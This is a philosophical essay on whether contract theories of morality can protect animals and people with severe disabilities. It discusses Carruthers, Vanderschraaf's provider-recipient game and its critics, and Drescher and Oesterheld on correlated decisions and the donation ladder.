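People can have duties concerning animals without owing anything to the animals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* calls theories of this kind indirect, and lists Aquinas, Kant and Carruthers among their defenders. One such duty comes from property. If I kill your dog, I wrong you, as I would by burning your car. But this duty does not forbid you to beat your own dog, and it does not protect most wild animals, since they have no owner.

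A more promising source of protection for animals is the distress of people who love them. Carruthers compares this distress to the public's interest in a fine old building, which may limit what the owner can do to the building. This would explain why we should not beat dogs in the street, and why a serious human need comes first. However, he thinks it covers only suffering that others cannot avoid witnessing. He thinks one could answer "If it upsets you, don't think about it" to people who are upset by what happens inside factory farms.

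Carruthers tests this account with a story about Astrid, a rich woman who leaves the solar system for ever in a private rocket, taking the *Mona Lisa* and a cat. Out of boredom she throws darts at the painting, and then at the cat. Carruthers is willing to grant that she does nothing wrong to the painting, but he thinks what she does to the cat is plainly wrong. The feelings of animal lovers cannot be the reason, because no one else will ever know what she did.

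A later chapter, *Contractualism and Character*, argues that the act is wrong because of what it reveals about Astrid. The parties know that people act mostly from habit and feeling, and that everyone will need help at some time. They cannot require everybody to help each person in need, since someone whose wallet was stolen would then receive bus fare from everyone. So they agree that each person should develop a general sympathy for others. Torturing a cat shows that Astrid has not done so, and we may blame her even though she will never meet another human being. A person with the right character helps an animal for the animal's sake, without thinking about self-improvement, but the parties value that character only because of how such people treat other people.

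This protection depends on a psychological link between cruelty to animals and cruelty to people. Carruthers thinks the link is a product of Western culture, in which people keep pets and teach children kindness by telling them not to pull the cat's whiskers. If people elsewhere strangle a dog slowly because they think it improves the meat, this may be unrelated to how they treat one another. His evidence for the link, in the later essay, is what an officer of a British animal charity told him about the people it prosecutes. Even if the officer was right about them, it does not follow that a farm worker who gets used to the suffering of pigs will become less kind to people. Carruthers thinks that such workers can keep their attitude to animals separate from their attitude to people, and that they are not cruel, because earning a living is a serious enough motive. He judges people who hunt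 for sport more harshly, because their pleasure is trivial compared with the suffering they cause.

Animals would lose most of this protection if people learned to be kind to one another and indifferent to animals. Carruthers thinks that popular concern for animals distracts people from human hunger and pollution, and that we should try to reduce that concern.

### Whether the argument condemns factory farming

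In *Contractarianism Gone Wild* (1994), Boonin-Vail accepts Carruthers's premises for the sake of argument and tries to show that they imply that factory farming is wrong. Behind the veil of ignorance, you do not know whether you will enjoy cheap meat or be unable to stop thinking about how the animals suffer. Boonin-Vail argues that you would choose a rule against factory farming because the distressed person has more to lose. Keeping the suffering out of sight does not change this, because people still know about it, and telling them not to think about it does not relieve their distress. Carruthers had compared these distressed people to those who are upset by what others do in bed. Boonin-Vail replies that forbidding gay sex would harm gay people far more than it would help the people it upsets, whereas Carruthers himself is willing to call the benefits of factory farming trivial.

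This is a good argument against Carruthers, but it protects animals only by adding up human distress. Boonin-Vail admits that the same method might condemn harmless private conduct if enough people found it upsetting, but says this would be a problem for contractualism, not for his argument. To the objection that perfectly secret farms would cause no distress, he replies that the parties would refuse to let companies keep such secrets because secrecy would permit other abuses.

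Boonin-Vail also turns the argument from character against Carruthers. The parties are deciding which jobs should exist, so they need not accept factory farming just because some people now make a living from it. Workers who just want a wage would be as happy with other jobs. Customers have no livelihood at stake, and someone who orders meat lasagne instead of vegetable lasagne is paying for an animal's suffering to get a slightly nicer meal. Boonin-Vail compares such a customer to a man who is too squeamish to murder his wife but can hire a killer without qualms. The comparison shows that paying someone else to cause harm is no excuse, but not that people who buy meat are more likely to mistreat other people, which is what the parties care about. Since most people who eat factory-farmed meat seem no less kind to their neighbours than vegetarians are, Carruthers can probably resist this version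 of the argument, but only because his theory doesn't count animal suffering against a practice unless it is evidence of how people will treat each other.

### Whether the inclusion of all humans is ad hoc

Boonin-Vail also objects to Carruthers's account of moral standing. According to Carruthers, infants have standing because the parties have good reason to want everyone to accept a morality that gives it to them, and there is no further question of whether infants really merit it. But the parties also want people to care about animals for the animals' own sakes, since a sympathetic character involves this, so by the same test animals should have standing too. Carruthers calls the belief that animals have standing an "illusion" to which kind people are prone. Boonin-Vail replies that the standing of infants would then be an illusion as well.

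A defender of Carruthers could say that the parties adopt a rule giving infants rights but only encourage a feeling in the case of animals. This is a real difference, but it depends on a prediction that society would be unstable without the rule for infants and stable without a rule for animals. Carruthers expects this because attachment to pets is not universal and is rarely as deep as attachment to relatives. He also discounts violence by militant animal activists, because they act on moral beliefs, which the parties have to ignore.

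The parties know the general facts of human psychology and have selfish reasons to take them into account, so including all humans is not ad hoc in the way that appointing representatives for animals would be. Carruthers also insists that infants have the same basic rights as adults, although the parties reach those rights by a different route. But the explanation seems wrong. On this account, an infant has rights and a chimpanzee with greater abilities has none because adults are more attached to infants and would cause more trouble if anyone harmed them. If people stopped loving their infants and ageing parents, the argument from stability would fail. The fear of abuse might still protect them, but only as long as people could not be trusted to draw lines among human beings.

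### Standing that the parties confer

Human beings could also agree to give animals standing. Andrew I. Cohen defends this proposal, using Christopher Morris's distinction between primary standing, which belongs to those who can agree to mutual restraint, and secondary standing, which they can confer on others. Infants and many animals could have secondary standing. Similarly, a life insurance company owes money to a policy's beneficiary under a contract that other people made.

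Suppose that confining pigs is worth 2 to Ann, who likes cheap pork, and that ending the practice is worth 5 to Beth, who cares about pigs. Beth can offer Ann a concession on some other matter, worth 3 to each of them, in return for a rule against confining pigs. Ann is then better off by 1 and Beth by 2, although the pigs have contributed nothing. Gauthier's bargainers ignore their feelings for one another, but it is less clear whether Beth must also ignore her feelings for pigs, which are not parties to the agreement. If she must, she has no reason to offer Ann anything for the rule.

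Cohen thinks the standing animals get this way could be enough to require what people ordinarily call decent treatment, even if it is not equal to ours. In the earlier paper, he says standing can vary in how many people it binds, which of an animal's interests count, and how easily other considerations override them. He expects the parties to favour humans when interests conflict, and to give some animals no standing. His example is the Gila monster, a venomous lizard whose saliva yields compounds useful in treating diabetes. The parties might owe it no consideration and still forbid people from destroying it without a reason, because they want the medicine.

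If Beth alone lost interest in pigs, she would still be bound, just as a constrained maximizer keeps an agreement that no longer serves her. But if people in general stopped caring, the protection would not last. In the example, if ending confinement were worth only 1 to Beth, she could not offer Ann enough to cover her loss of 2. Cohen accepts that what the parties agree on may change as they change, and that they have no reason to protect an animal whose advocates have too little bargaining power. A being's direct standing can therefore be fragile. People would owe a pig decent treatment for the pig's own sake, but only because enough of them had cared about pigs to include it in the agreement. Animals might similarly enter an acausal compromise through the values of participants who care about them.

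### Protection that does not depend on anyone's concern

Tom Regan, an American philosopher who defended animal rights, asked why Rawls's parties should know their species if they do not know their character or their place in society. If they did not know it, they would protect pigs in case they turned out to be pigs. In *Contractarianism and Animal Rights* (1997), Mark Rowlands used Rawls's own reasoning to support a similar proposal. He argued that nobody deserves to be born rational, rich or talented, so the veil should hide rationality too. The parties would protect animals even if they cared nothing for them, because each party would be looking after itself.

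*Contractualism and Animals* contains Carruthers's first reply to Regan. He grants that rational agents could set aside the knowledge that they are rational. But he thinks our concept of morality evolved because it helped humans cooperate, and that if we stretched it to cover animals equally, we could no longer explain where it came from or why we should care about it. In his later essay, Carruthers adds that the veil hides only what people widely agree to be morally irrelevant, and that most people think species is relevant. This reply is weak because he would not let the parties rely on a belief that animals matter. Carruthers admits that the design of the veil draws on moral beliefs, and he prefers Scanlon's version, in which women would veto a rule that favoured men. But an infant would not veto a rule that favoured adults, just as an animal would not veto a rule that favoured humans.

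His first reply is harder to answer. Behind the veil, a selfish person has reason to protect pigs, but a real person knows that he is not a pig. Unless he already thinks it fair to ignore that fact, the choice he would have made in ignorance gives him no reason to change what he eats. Gauthier could raise the same objection to Rawls's protection of weak humans.

Another response is to stop expecting one theory to cover everything. Rawls, in a passage Boonin-Vail quotes, did not claim that the idea of a contract could settle how we should treat animals. Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), considered the formula "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Under it, people may not sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others, but they may sacrifice an animal when the benefits outweigh its loss. A contractarian could replace the Kantian half with agreement, so that people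 owe one another whatever they would agree to and owe animals a fair weighing of their welfare. Hume held a roughly similar view, in which justice applies among equals and the laws of humanity apply to the treatment of the powerless. If the benefits of factory farming are as trivial as Carruthers is willing to assume, factory farming would be wrong under this morality.

An animal's pain would still count if everyone stopped caring about it, so the duty to spare animals would survive, but it would not come from the agreement. It would therefore give no one a self-interested reason to spare them, and Gauthier wanted a theory that provided such reasons. It is also unclear where infants and people with severe intellectual disabilities belong. If the agreement covers only those who can reason, they fall with animals under the weighing of welfare, and a large enough benefit to others could justify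 harming them. If it covers all humans, the contractarian needs another argument for including them, because weighing welfare does not favour one species, and a bargain for mutual advantage includes only those from whom the others can gain.

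## People with severe disabilities and the argument from repeated aid

A person born with severe paralysis may fully understand an agreement and want to keep it, yet produce less than she needs to live. In a mutual-advantage theory, others have reason to include her only if they gain by it, so her understanding and willingness are not enough.

Eriksson (2024), in *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta* ("Justice as mutual advantage"), illustrates mutual-advantage theories with five people who grow tomatoes together. One is bad at weeding and another has trouble with the watering, but together they grow far more than they could separately. It would be kind to give some tomatoes to an outsider who took no part, but he cannot complain of injustice if they refuse. Mutual-advantage theorists see society as a much larger garden. According to the vulnerability objection, this cannot be all there is to justice.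 If justice only divides what contributors produce among those contributors, people who never contribute have no claim of justice to any of it, not even to what they need to stay alive.

In this debate, "vulnerable" means unable to add to the cooperative surplus through one's own efforts. Since most people can contribute something, Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, counts a person as vulnerable if she adds less than she would draw out. The physicist Stephen Hawking was not vulnerable in this sense despite his paralysis, but someone who needs constant care and can do only a few hours of light work is. Everyone is vulnerable at some point, as a child or during an illness, but some people are vulnerable all their lives.

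The objection rests on a distinction the philosopher Allen Buchanan drew in 1990. Justice as reciprocity bases a person's claims on what she contributes or could contribute, while what he called subject-centred justice bases them on who she is, whether or not anyone gains from her. According to Lister, Buchanan and several others concluded that contract theories leave people with severe disabilities to charity instead of giving them justice.

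In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum extended the charge from Gauthier, who accepted this exclusion, to Rawls, who had hoped to avoid it. Rawls assumed that all citizens contribute normally over a whole life and postponed the case of people who never can. Nussbaum objected that his measure of advantage ignores the extra resources a person with a disability may need to live as well as others. She also objected that his description of citizens leaves out people with serious mental disabilities, although many of them are capable of "complex forms of reciprocity". In her own theory, justice guarantees a decent life to every being with dignity. She values productive work, but *Citizenship, Ability, and Contribution* (2023) quotes her as denying that productivity is "a main end of social life".

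### Vanderschraaf's game of providers and recipients

Peter Vanderschraaf thinks a mutual-advantage theorist can answer the objection without giving up self-interest. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he argues that critics assume a Contribution Requirement, the rule that only those who contribute to the surplus may share in it. He developed the reply in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019), which treats rules of justice as conventions that people follow because each gains by doing so when the others do.

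Under such a convention, people can expect others to cooperate with them if they keep the rules and to stop if they break them. This excludes people who could do their part but refuse. But a person who can do nothing neither keeps nor breaks the rules, so whether she receives a share remains open. Vanderschraaf used a model called the Indefinitely Repeated Provider-Recipient Game to try to show that self-interested people could give her one.

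As Eriksson describes it, the game lasts for an unknown number of periods, and in each period the members of a community meet in new pairs. One member of each pair, the provider, produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the other, the recipient. An active recipient can accept or reject the offer, and rejecting it destroys the good for both. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider can safely keep everything. Chance assigns the roles, so a member who provides in one period may be inactive in the next.

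All members follow the same rule. A person is innocent if he has always offered half to innocent partners, and guilty if he has ever offered an innocent partner less. Providers give half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject any offer from a guilty one. An inactive person never makes an offer, so she never becomes guilty, and every provider owes her half.

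A numerical example shows why this could suit selfish people. Suppose consuming the whole good is worth 10 to a person and consuming half is worth 7, because the first half meets more urgent needs. In a community of 100, 50 people provide in each period and 50 receive. Ten of the 100 can never provide. The other 90, the ordinary members, rotate through all the roles, and at any time 20 of them are active recipients and 20 are inactive.

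If everyone shares with everyone, an ordinary member gets 7 in every period. If providers share only with active recipients, who can retaliate, an ordinary member gets 10 when she provides and her partner is inactive, but nothing when she is inactive herself. She provides in five periods out of nine and averages 6.44 per period. Ordinary members are therefore better off sharing with inactive people, which works like insurance.

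A provider who faces an inactive partner can gain 3 by keeping the whole good, but he then becomes guilty. From then on he gets nothing as a recipient or as a provider with an active partner. He keeps 10 only when he is the provider and his partner is inactive, which happens in a third of all periods, so his average drops from 7 to 3.33. He therefore gains 3 once and loses an average of 3.67 in every later period.

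Let *δ* be the probability that the game continues after each period. It can also stand for patience, meaning the weight a provider gives to the next period compared with this one. The expected number of later periods is *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so refusing does not pay if

3 ≤ 3.67 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which holds when *δ* is at least 0.45. If *δ* is 0.9, a provider who refuses gains 3 and loses 33. If *δ* is 0.3, he loses only about 1.6, and the practice collapses. The providers therefore need only moderate patience, but they do need to know how each partner has behaved in the past.

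They must also be willing to carry out the penalties. Providers gain by giving nothing to a guilty recipient. An active recipient usually loses nothing by rejecting a guilty provider's offer, since the provider has no reason to offer her anything. If he made her a generous offer, she would lose by rejecting it, so the rule would also have to count accepting it as an offence.

Vanderschraaf also considers an unlucky member whose partners are inactive whenever she provides. According to Eriksson, he found that even she gains from universal sharing if she is inactive herself more than 0.2929 of the time. The numbers above give nearly the same result. If she is never an active recipient, universal sharing gives her 7 in every period, while the narrower rule gives her 10 when she provides and nothing otherwise. The narrower rule is therefore worse for her on average once she is inactive more than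 30 percent of the time. This threshold becomes 0.2929 if half the good is worth about 0.707 of the whole.

### Why the providers could leave out those who never provide

So far, the comparison has been between sharing with everyone and sharing only with active recipients. Eriksson's main criticism is that the providers have a third option, which is to share with everyone except the people who will never provide.

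| Providers share half with | Average for an ordinary member | Average for someone who never provides |
|---|---|---|
| **Active recipients only** | 6.44 | 0 |
| **Everyone** | 7 | 7 |
| **Everyone except those who never provide** | 7.33 | 0 |

Under the third rule, ordinary members keep all of their insurance and stop helping ten people who will never help them in return. The penalties are the same, except that a provider who gives nothing to one of the ten stays innocent. The rule is also slightly easier to sustain. A provider who becomes guilty now loses 4 per period instead of 3.67, so *δ* needs to be only about 0.43.

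Vanderschraaf can reply that once the inclusive rule exists, nobody gains by being the first to break it. This is true, and may explain why such rules can last even among people with little sympathy for one another. But all 90 ordinary members would gain by changing the rule together, and the other ten could not stop them. Vanderschraaf claims only that self-interested people *can* agree to share equally. As Eriksson points out, almost any behaviour can be an equilibrium if people punish those who depart from it, so we still need to know why selfish people would punish departures from the inclusive rule.

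Suppose the rule instead required a provider whose partner is one of the ten to leave half the good at a shrine, where it rots, and the others treated him as guilty if he didn't. Ordinary members would still get 7 per period, and *δ* would still have to be at least 0.45, so for them this rule is exactly as good as feeding the ten. Their advantage therefore explains why they insure one another, but it gives them no reason to prefer helping the permanently vulnerable to wasting the food.

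Vanderschraaf (2011) concludes that a theory without the Contribution Requirement might extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some nonhuman creatures, so its real problem is that it may include too much. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, thinks unlimited inclusion is as unattractive as narrow exclusion. Both problems arise because the game does not require a recipient to have any particular feature, so the model gives no basis for deciding whom to include.

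Eriksson concludes that Vanderschraaf has brought in a moral premise, that people need to contribute only if they can. Vanderschraaf had criticized Gauthier, much as Lehning did, for giving the bargainers rights before they had agreed on any. Weithman (2021), in *Justice & its motives*, also worries that Vanderschraaf goes outside mutual advantage, as Vanderschraaf accuses others of doing.

### Could leaving them out be too costly?

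Selfish providers might still include everyone if they could not tell who will never contribute, or if finding out took more resources than exclusion would save. In the example, excluding the ten permanently vulnerable people gains each ordinary member only 0.33 per period. If only one person in 100 were permanently vulnerable, the gain would be about 0.03, and even a small amount of resources spent on checking would outweigh it.

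Eriksson grants that this may explain how people came to feel they should share with the vulnerable, since our distant ancestors may have gained little by keeping track of who could never contribute. But she doubts it gives modern providers a reason to keep sharing. Severe disabilities are often easy to recognize, and many benefits go specifically to people who have them, so a government could abolish those benefits at little administrative cost. Her objection seems right about disability pensions and personal assistants, but less so about roads or an emergency ward that treats whoever arrives. People with severe disabilities would therefore keep the services that are hardest to deny them, and those may not be the ones they need most.

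Other philosophers argue that people with severe disabilities contribute more than economists count. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggest that they contribute by trusting others, which makes society more trusting. Andrea Sangiovanni bases duties of justice on what citizens do to uphold the state, which includes obeying the law as well as paying taxes. Eriksson replies that selfish providers would ask what these contributions are worth to them. Able-bodied people can be trusting too, and a person who could do little harm if she tried cannot expect much in return for obeying the law. Others might agree to leave her alone if she keeps the peace, but she also needs food and care.

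Love is a more valuable contribution, and parents may gladly support a disabled child for the sake of it. But the other providers do not receive this love, so they have no reason to help pay. Some disabled people, like some able-bodied people, are not especially affectionate, and others have relatives whom nobody could love. Eriksson also points out that such a bargain would change family life, since a woman who would starve if her brother stopped feeling loved could not safely be in a bad mood or ask to be left alone.

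Society could also enable more people to contribute. A person who cannot walk is much less disabled where buildings have ramps, and rehabilitation can make some people net contributors. A selfish majority would pay for ramps and rehabilitation only when it expected to get more back than it spent. Mutual advantage may therefore justify some of this spending, but the people who need the most expensive help are the least likely to get it.

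A person who did not yet know her own position would choose universal sharing. With a one-in-ten chance of never being able to provide, she would expect an average of 7 under universal sharing and 6.6 if providers left out the ten. Rawls's parties would have the same reason only if he dropped his assumption that every citizen they choose for can contribute. Someone who makes updateless choices would have this reason if she counts being born disabled among the positions she might have occupied. Vanderschraaf's providers do not have it, because they already know that they are not among the ten and choose by what benefits them now.

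### Whether possible concern is enough

Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, argues that critics have conflated three complaints: that a mutual-advantage theory can never protect the vulnerable, that it protects them only if circumstances happen to be right, and that it probably won't protect them. He thinks Vanderschraaf's game answers the first, because a single example refutes a claim of impossibility. He concedes the second, and says defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a theory of justice. He leaves the third to further research into the conditions that make inclusion likely and the conditions that make people vulnerable.

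This is a fair account of what the game achieves, but few critics' objections depend on the claim of impossibility. They usually mean that justice *requires* concern for the vulnerable in every society, and one equilibrium in which people show that concern cannot establish this. No theory can guarantee that people will behave well, but Nussbaum's at least implies that a community which abandons its ten permanent recipients acts unjustly, whatever the others gain by it. A theorist who counts every stable and mutually beneficial convention as just would have to call the same community just. Vanderschraaf can avoid this conclusion only by judging conventions by a standard other than advantage.

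Van Schoelandt also distinguishes receiving the benefits of justice from having standing to demand them. In the game, a provider gives half to a permanently inactive partner because other people would otherwise punish him. She cannot punish him herself, and if he refused and the others agreed to overlook it, nothing in the model would give her a complaint of her own. She therefore receives a full share, but it is not clear that she has direct standing to demand it.

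Sugden doubts that the arrangement is mutually advantageous. Vanderschraaf's model builds on Sugden's Mutual Aid Game, which represents the collections that British workers took for a sick workmate before the welfare state. In each period, one randomly chosen worker is sick, and the others contribute if he is in good standing. A worker who fails to contribute loses his good standing, but he can regain it by making the next contribution the rule requires.

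Suppose there are ten workers, and each contribution is a loss of 1 to the giver and a gain of 3 to the person who is sick. If one of the ten can never contribute but falls sick as often as the rest, each of the other nine gains an average of 1.5 per period from a scheme that includes him. That is better than having no scheme, but each would gain 1.6 from a scheme that left him out, so including him leaves each of them 0.1 worse off per period. Sugden adds that such practices probably begin as understandings between pairs of people, and that no self-interested person would reach one with someone who could never help in return.

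Sugden still thinks the nine might include their workmate. People who are used to the rule "everyone who is not sick should contribute" could easily come to read it as "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". Or they might find it inhumane to refuse him. Once they include him, it is in each worker's interest to comply, and people will resent anyone who doesn't. Sugden thinks this makes helping the workmate a real obligation, though one of humanity, and he sees no reason to insist on the word "justice".

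Eriksson thinks that calling a society ungenerous is a much weaker charge than calling it unjust, and that people who have to appeal to others' kindness are in a weaker position than people who can claim a share as their due. She adds that charity is seldom enough to secure a decent life for everyone. Sugden has a partial answer, because duties of humanity can be legally binding. In Hume's Britain, the law required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants from local property taxes. A disabled person with a legal right to support is much safer than one who depends on gifts. But in Sugden's account the workers include their workmate out of habit or sympathy, and self-interest only helps to keep the rule in force afterwards, so a community with neither habit nor sympathy would not have adopted the rule.

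### Reciprocity from those who are able

Another way to include people with disabilities is to change what reciprocity demands of them. Barry had objected that even people who sincerely return good for good owe nothing to those who cannot do any good for them. Lister replies that the purpose of reciprocity in fair sharing is a relationship in which people recognize one another as equals. Someone who could do his part but refuses denies the others that recognition, while someone who is unable to do it does not. On his view, our duty to share therefore depends on reasonable assurance that others will reciprocate *if they can*.

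The example of the tomato growers supports this distinction. Eriksson observes that it seems fair to refuse tomatoes to someone who chose not to help, but much less fair to refuse them to someone who wanted to help and couldn't, especially if she has no other way to live. Lister concludes that people with severe disabilities have a claim like anyone else's to the benefits of cooperation. He also thinks justice requires the services and adjustments they need to take part in social life, because otherwise they would constantly depend on the goodwill of particular people. But he does not think a society must spend everything it has on ever smaller improvements for its most disabled member.

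Like a participant in acausal cooperation, a person can meet Lister's condition without being able to deliver anything, as long as she would do her part if she could. But Lister bases the duty to share on the moral value of an equal relationship, so his argument gives providers who care only about their own share no reason to share. Vanderschraaf tried to do without that moral premise.

Lister also accepts that people who are wholly incapable of a relationship of mutual recognition have no claims of justice, unless they had the capacity in the past or will have it in the future. Infants and people with dementia therefore have such claims, but a person with a profound cognitive disability from birth does not. She is owed only humanity, which forbids us to cause her pointless suffering. Lister does not regard this implication as a flaw in his view. He adds that some duties do not depend on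 reciprocity. For example, I must save a drowning man if I easily can, even if he would not have saved me. According to New Books Network's *Andrew Lister, "Justice and Reciprocity" (Oxford UP, 2024)*, in his 2024 book *Justice and Reciprocity* he treats reciprocity as a condition that limits other duties, and tries to explain why some duties of justice are free of it.

### Sharing goals instead of making agreements

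Cook tries to include more people by asking less of the parties to an agreement. He rejects what he calls differential inclusion, in which people who are able to make agreements set the rules and then provide separately for those who aren't. For example, trustees might speak for disabled people, or a later law might guarantee them a minimum income. Cook thinks this leaves them with a lower status that depends on other people's concern for them.

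Cook starts from the difference between sharing an intention and sharing a goal. Two adults who intend to paint a house together each know what the other intends, and know that they intend to do it together. A small child cannot manage this, but she can put away toys with an adult. They pick up different toys, keep out of each other's way and wait their turn at the box. They share a goal, and each comes to rely on the other. Cook argues that such reliance can create duties even though nobody has promised anything. An adult who has led a child to count on him should not simply walk off, and if she loses interest, he should not blame her as he would another adult.

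Cook counts people who can share goals in this way as equal parties to a contractualist morality. They include children and many people with cognitive disabilities, but not people in a persistent vegetative state or many kinds of nonhuman animals. This improves on theories that require parties to reason about general rules. It is less clear that the account supports claims to resources. A person who tidies a room with me can expect me to finish the job, but it does not follow that strangers owe her a wheelchair or a lifetime of care. To establish those obligations, Cook needs the contractualist premise that we should live on terms acceptable to every party, which a selfish provider does not accept.

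*Citizenship, Ability, and Contribution* defends a more demanding view, drawing partly on interviews with eleven professionals in Ontario who help adults with significant cognitive disabilities make choices about their own lives. The interviewees said that full citizenship involves having something worthwhile to offer and being in relationships where others value it. This is modest evidence about what disabled people want, because the interviewees were reporting other people's wishes and only a small minority of disabled people use such services. But it is relevant to a risk in Nussbaum's approach. If a society excuses people from contributing because of a disability, it may assume that they can't contribute and never create the opportunities that would let them.

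The paper therefore retains contribution as a condition of full citizenship but defines it broadly. A person contributes when she chooses to do something because she knows someone else values it. She need not do paid work, but being present or giving others the chance to care for her is not enough. Others should presume that every person can contribute with the right support, and society should provide that support. Since some people may still be unable to meet the condition, the paper adds a separate duty of justice to meet everyone's basic needs, whether or not they contribute.

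## A strong civilization meets a weak one

Selfish providers gain nothing from a person who would do her part if she could but can't. They might still have a reason to help her if their choice is correlated with the choices of other people who can help them. Drescher based an account of moral conduct on this idea in *Good and Real* (2006). Oesterheld considers part of the book's seventh chapter the most extensive analysis of superrationality he knows. He reports that Drescher called the mechanism "subjunctive reciprocity" and used it to justify altruistic behaviour, even towards those who cannot reciprocate.

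### Acting for the sake of what one does not cause

In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher begins with a deterministic universe, in which each state can lead to only one future. A billion years ago, that universe was either in a state that leads to his raising his right hand now or in one that doesn't. If he wants, on a whim, for it to have been in the first kind of state, he need only raise his hand. This doesn't change or cause anything in the past, but he can't sensibly raise his hand and expect the past state to have been the other kind. Drescher concludes that it can make sense to act for the sake of something even if the act doesn't cause it.

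Drescher then points out that the person I help need not be the person who helps me. My decision whether to help you may mirror a third person's decision whether to help me, even if she never learns what I did. He thinks this holds even if I already know that she has helped me. He compares this to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts a million dollars in the large box only if it predicts that you would leave the thousand dollars in the small box on seeing the million. Drescher thinks you should leave the thousand even when you can see the million, because people who would take both boxes never find the million there.

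This gives a self-interested person a reason to follow something like the Golden Rule, but Drescher admits the argument is incomplete because it assumes that everyone involved is perfectly rational and knows the others are too. He leaves open whether the weaker link between ordinary people's choices is enough. *Good and Real* (2009), a review of the book on the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts Drescher's conclusions but finds his reasoning unconvincing. Drescher relies on a relation between choice and outcome that is supposed to be more than a correlation but less than a cause, and the reviewer cannot see what that could be. An evidential decision theorist needs only a correlation, so she can avoid this dispute.

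Drescher also hoped to derive what we ought to do from what is the case. Oesterheld objects that the argument starts from goals the agent already has. He observes that an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain had good reason to behave like a devout Catholic, but that this would be of little interest to philosophers looking for the foundations of morality. Someone who helps the weak because doing so is evidence that others will help her is also pursuing her own ends. The weak benefit, but they probably have no direct standing, since she would have no reason to help them if the correlation disappeared.

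### The donation ladder

Oesterheld tests this kind of reasoning with a game in which nobody can repay a benefactor. Many players stand in a line, and each must choose either C, which gives $5 to the next player, or D, which lets her keep $2. The first player has no benefactor, and the last has nobody to help. The players care only about their own money. They know that they think alike, but none knows her place in the line.

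If the line were a circle and the same players met repeatedly, ordinary self-interest might be enough. Each could copy what the player before her had done, so the effects of a player's gift would eventually return to her. But a single player who failed to pass them on would prevent this, and a larger circle is more likely to include such a player. In a line, a player can never affect those above her, however often they play. The player below has nothing to offer her, so she has no reason to bargain with that player, and a causal decision theorist will answer D.

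Oesterheld sees the same structure in a single life. If I cared only about my present experiences, I would have no ordinary reason to save for old age, because my older self can do nothing for me now. But my saving would be evidence that my younger selves had been considerate towards me.

Suppose the players' choices are perfectly correlated. If a player answers C, so does everyone above her, and she receives $5 unless she is at the top. If she answers D, she gets only her own $2. Let *q* be the probability she assigns to being at the top. C is then worth 5(1 − *q*) dollars and D is worth 2, so she should cooperate if *q* is below 0.6. In a line of 100 players, *q* is 0.01 and C is worth $4.95. Even in a line of two, where *q* is 0.5, C is worth $2.50.

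With a weaker correlation, she needs to be more confident that somebody is above her. Let *d* be the amount by which her own cooperation raises the probability that the player above cooperates. C is better if

5(1 − *q*)*d* > 2.

If *d* is 0.8, cooperation has a net benefit only if *q* is below 0.5. If *d* is 0.5, *q* must be below 0.2. If *d* is 0.4 or less, cooperation has no net benefit even for a player who is certain she is not at the top.

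The threshold also depends on how much more a gift is worth to its recipients than to the giver. In a branching version of the game, a player who chooses C gives $2 each to at least three players further down, and a player who chooses D keeps $5. A player with three benefactors would receive $6 if everyone cooperated, only slightly more than the $5 she gives up. Even with perfect correlation, she should cooperate only if *q* is below one sixth.

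### How the ladder unravels

Now suppose that each letter states the player's position. No. 1 knows that nobody can give her anything, so she keeps her $2. No. 2 can work out that No. 1, her only possible benefactor, will defect regardless, so she defects too. No. 3 can predict this, and the reasoning continues down the line until nobody cooperates. Game theorists use a similar argument to recommend defecting in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma if the players know the number of rounds.

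No. 1 defects because there is no one above her, which is not true of any other player. Her reason therefore differs from the kind of self-serving exception that correlated reasoning is supposed to prevent. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have similar reasons to exempt themselves, so if Dennis acts on his rule, a player called Dana will probably follow one that exempts Dana.

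Oesterheld suggests that players further down might avoid the collapse by not thinking about it. No. 42 defects only because she has worked out what 41 other players will do. If she instead treats No. 41 as someone in almost the same situation, she can still take her own cooperation as evidence that he will cooperate. This might work among people, who seldom follow an argument through 41 steps. It works poorly among very intelligent agents, because each would have to ignore an argument they could easily follow.

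Vague information does less damage than exact information. If the first two players learn only that they are the first two, each thinks she has an even chance of being No. 2, so C is still worth $2.50 to her. The unravelling begins when a player is confident enough that she is at the top.

Updateless choice would stop it from beginning at all. Before they learn their positions, 100 players with perfectly correlated choices can compare three policies.

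| Policy | Average per player | No. 1 receives |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody cooperates** | $2.00 | $2 |
| **Everyone except No. 1 cooperates** | $4.92 | $2 |
| **Everyone cooperates** | $4.95 | $0 |

Exempting No. 1 saves her $2 but costs No. 2 $5, so a player who might turn out to be either would reject the exemption. She would then cooperate even after learning that she was No. 1. The only exemption she would want is for No. 100, whose gift would reach nobody. In the table, exempting No. 1 lowers the average by only three cents, so most of the benefit of updateless choice comes from stopping the players further down from copying her refusal.

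### Why a strong civilization might spare a weak one

Oesterheld applies the ladder to a situation from science fiction. The universe contains many civilizations that arose at different times and differ enormously in power. Most of them partly conceal themselves, so none knows which is the strongest. You lead one of them, and you find another that cannot yet harness the energy of its own star and still suffers from diseases that your machines could cure instantly. Your advisers recommend destroying it and taking its resources. Oesterheld thinks that if your choice is correlated strongly enough with the choices of other civilizations, you have good reason to refuse, because you should expect stronger civilizations to treat you as you treat weaker ones.

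Hume's creatures are as defenceless as this civilization. In the example of the servant whom a strong party could hold down without loss, the strong party gives up 3 by choosing an agreement worth 5 over coercion worth 8. It gains 5 if a still stronger party chooses agreement over coercion when dealing with it. With perfect correlation, agreement is better if *q* is below 0.4, even though the servant can neither resist nor withhold work and never has to change places with the strong party.

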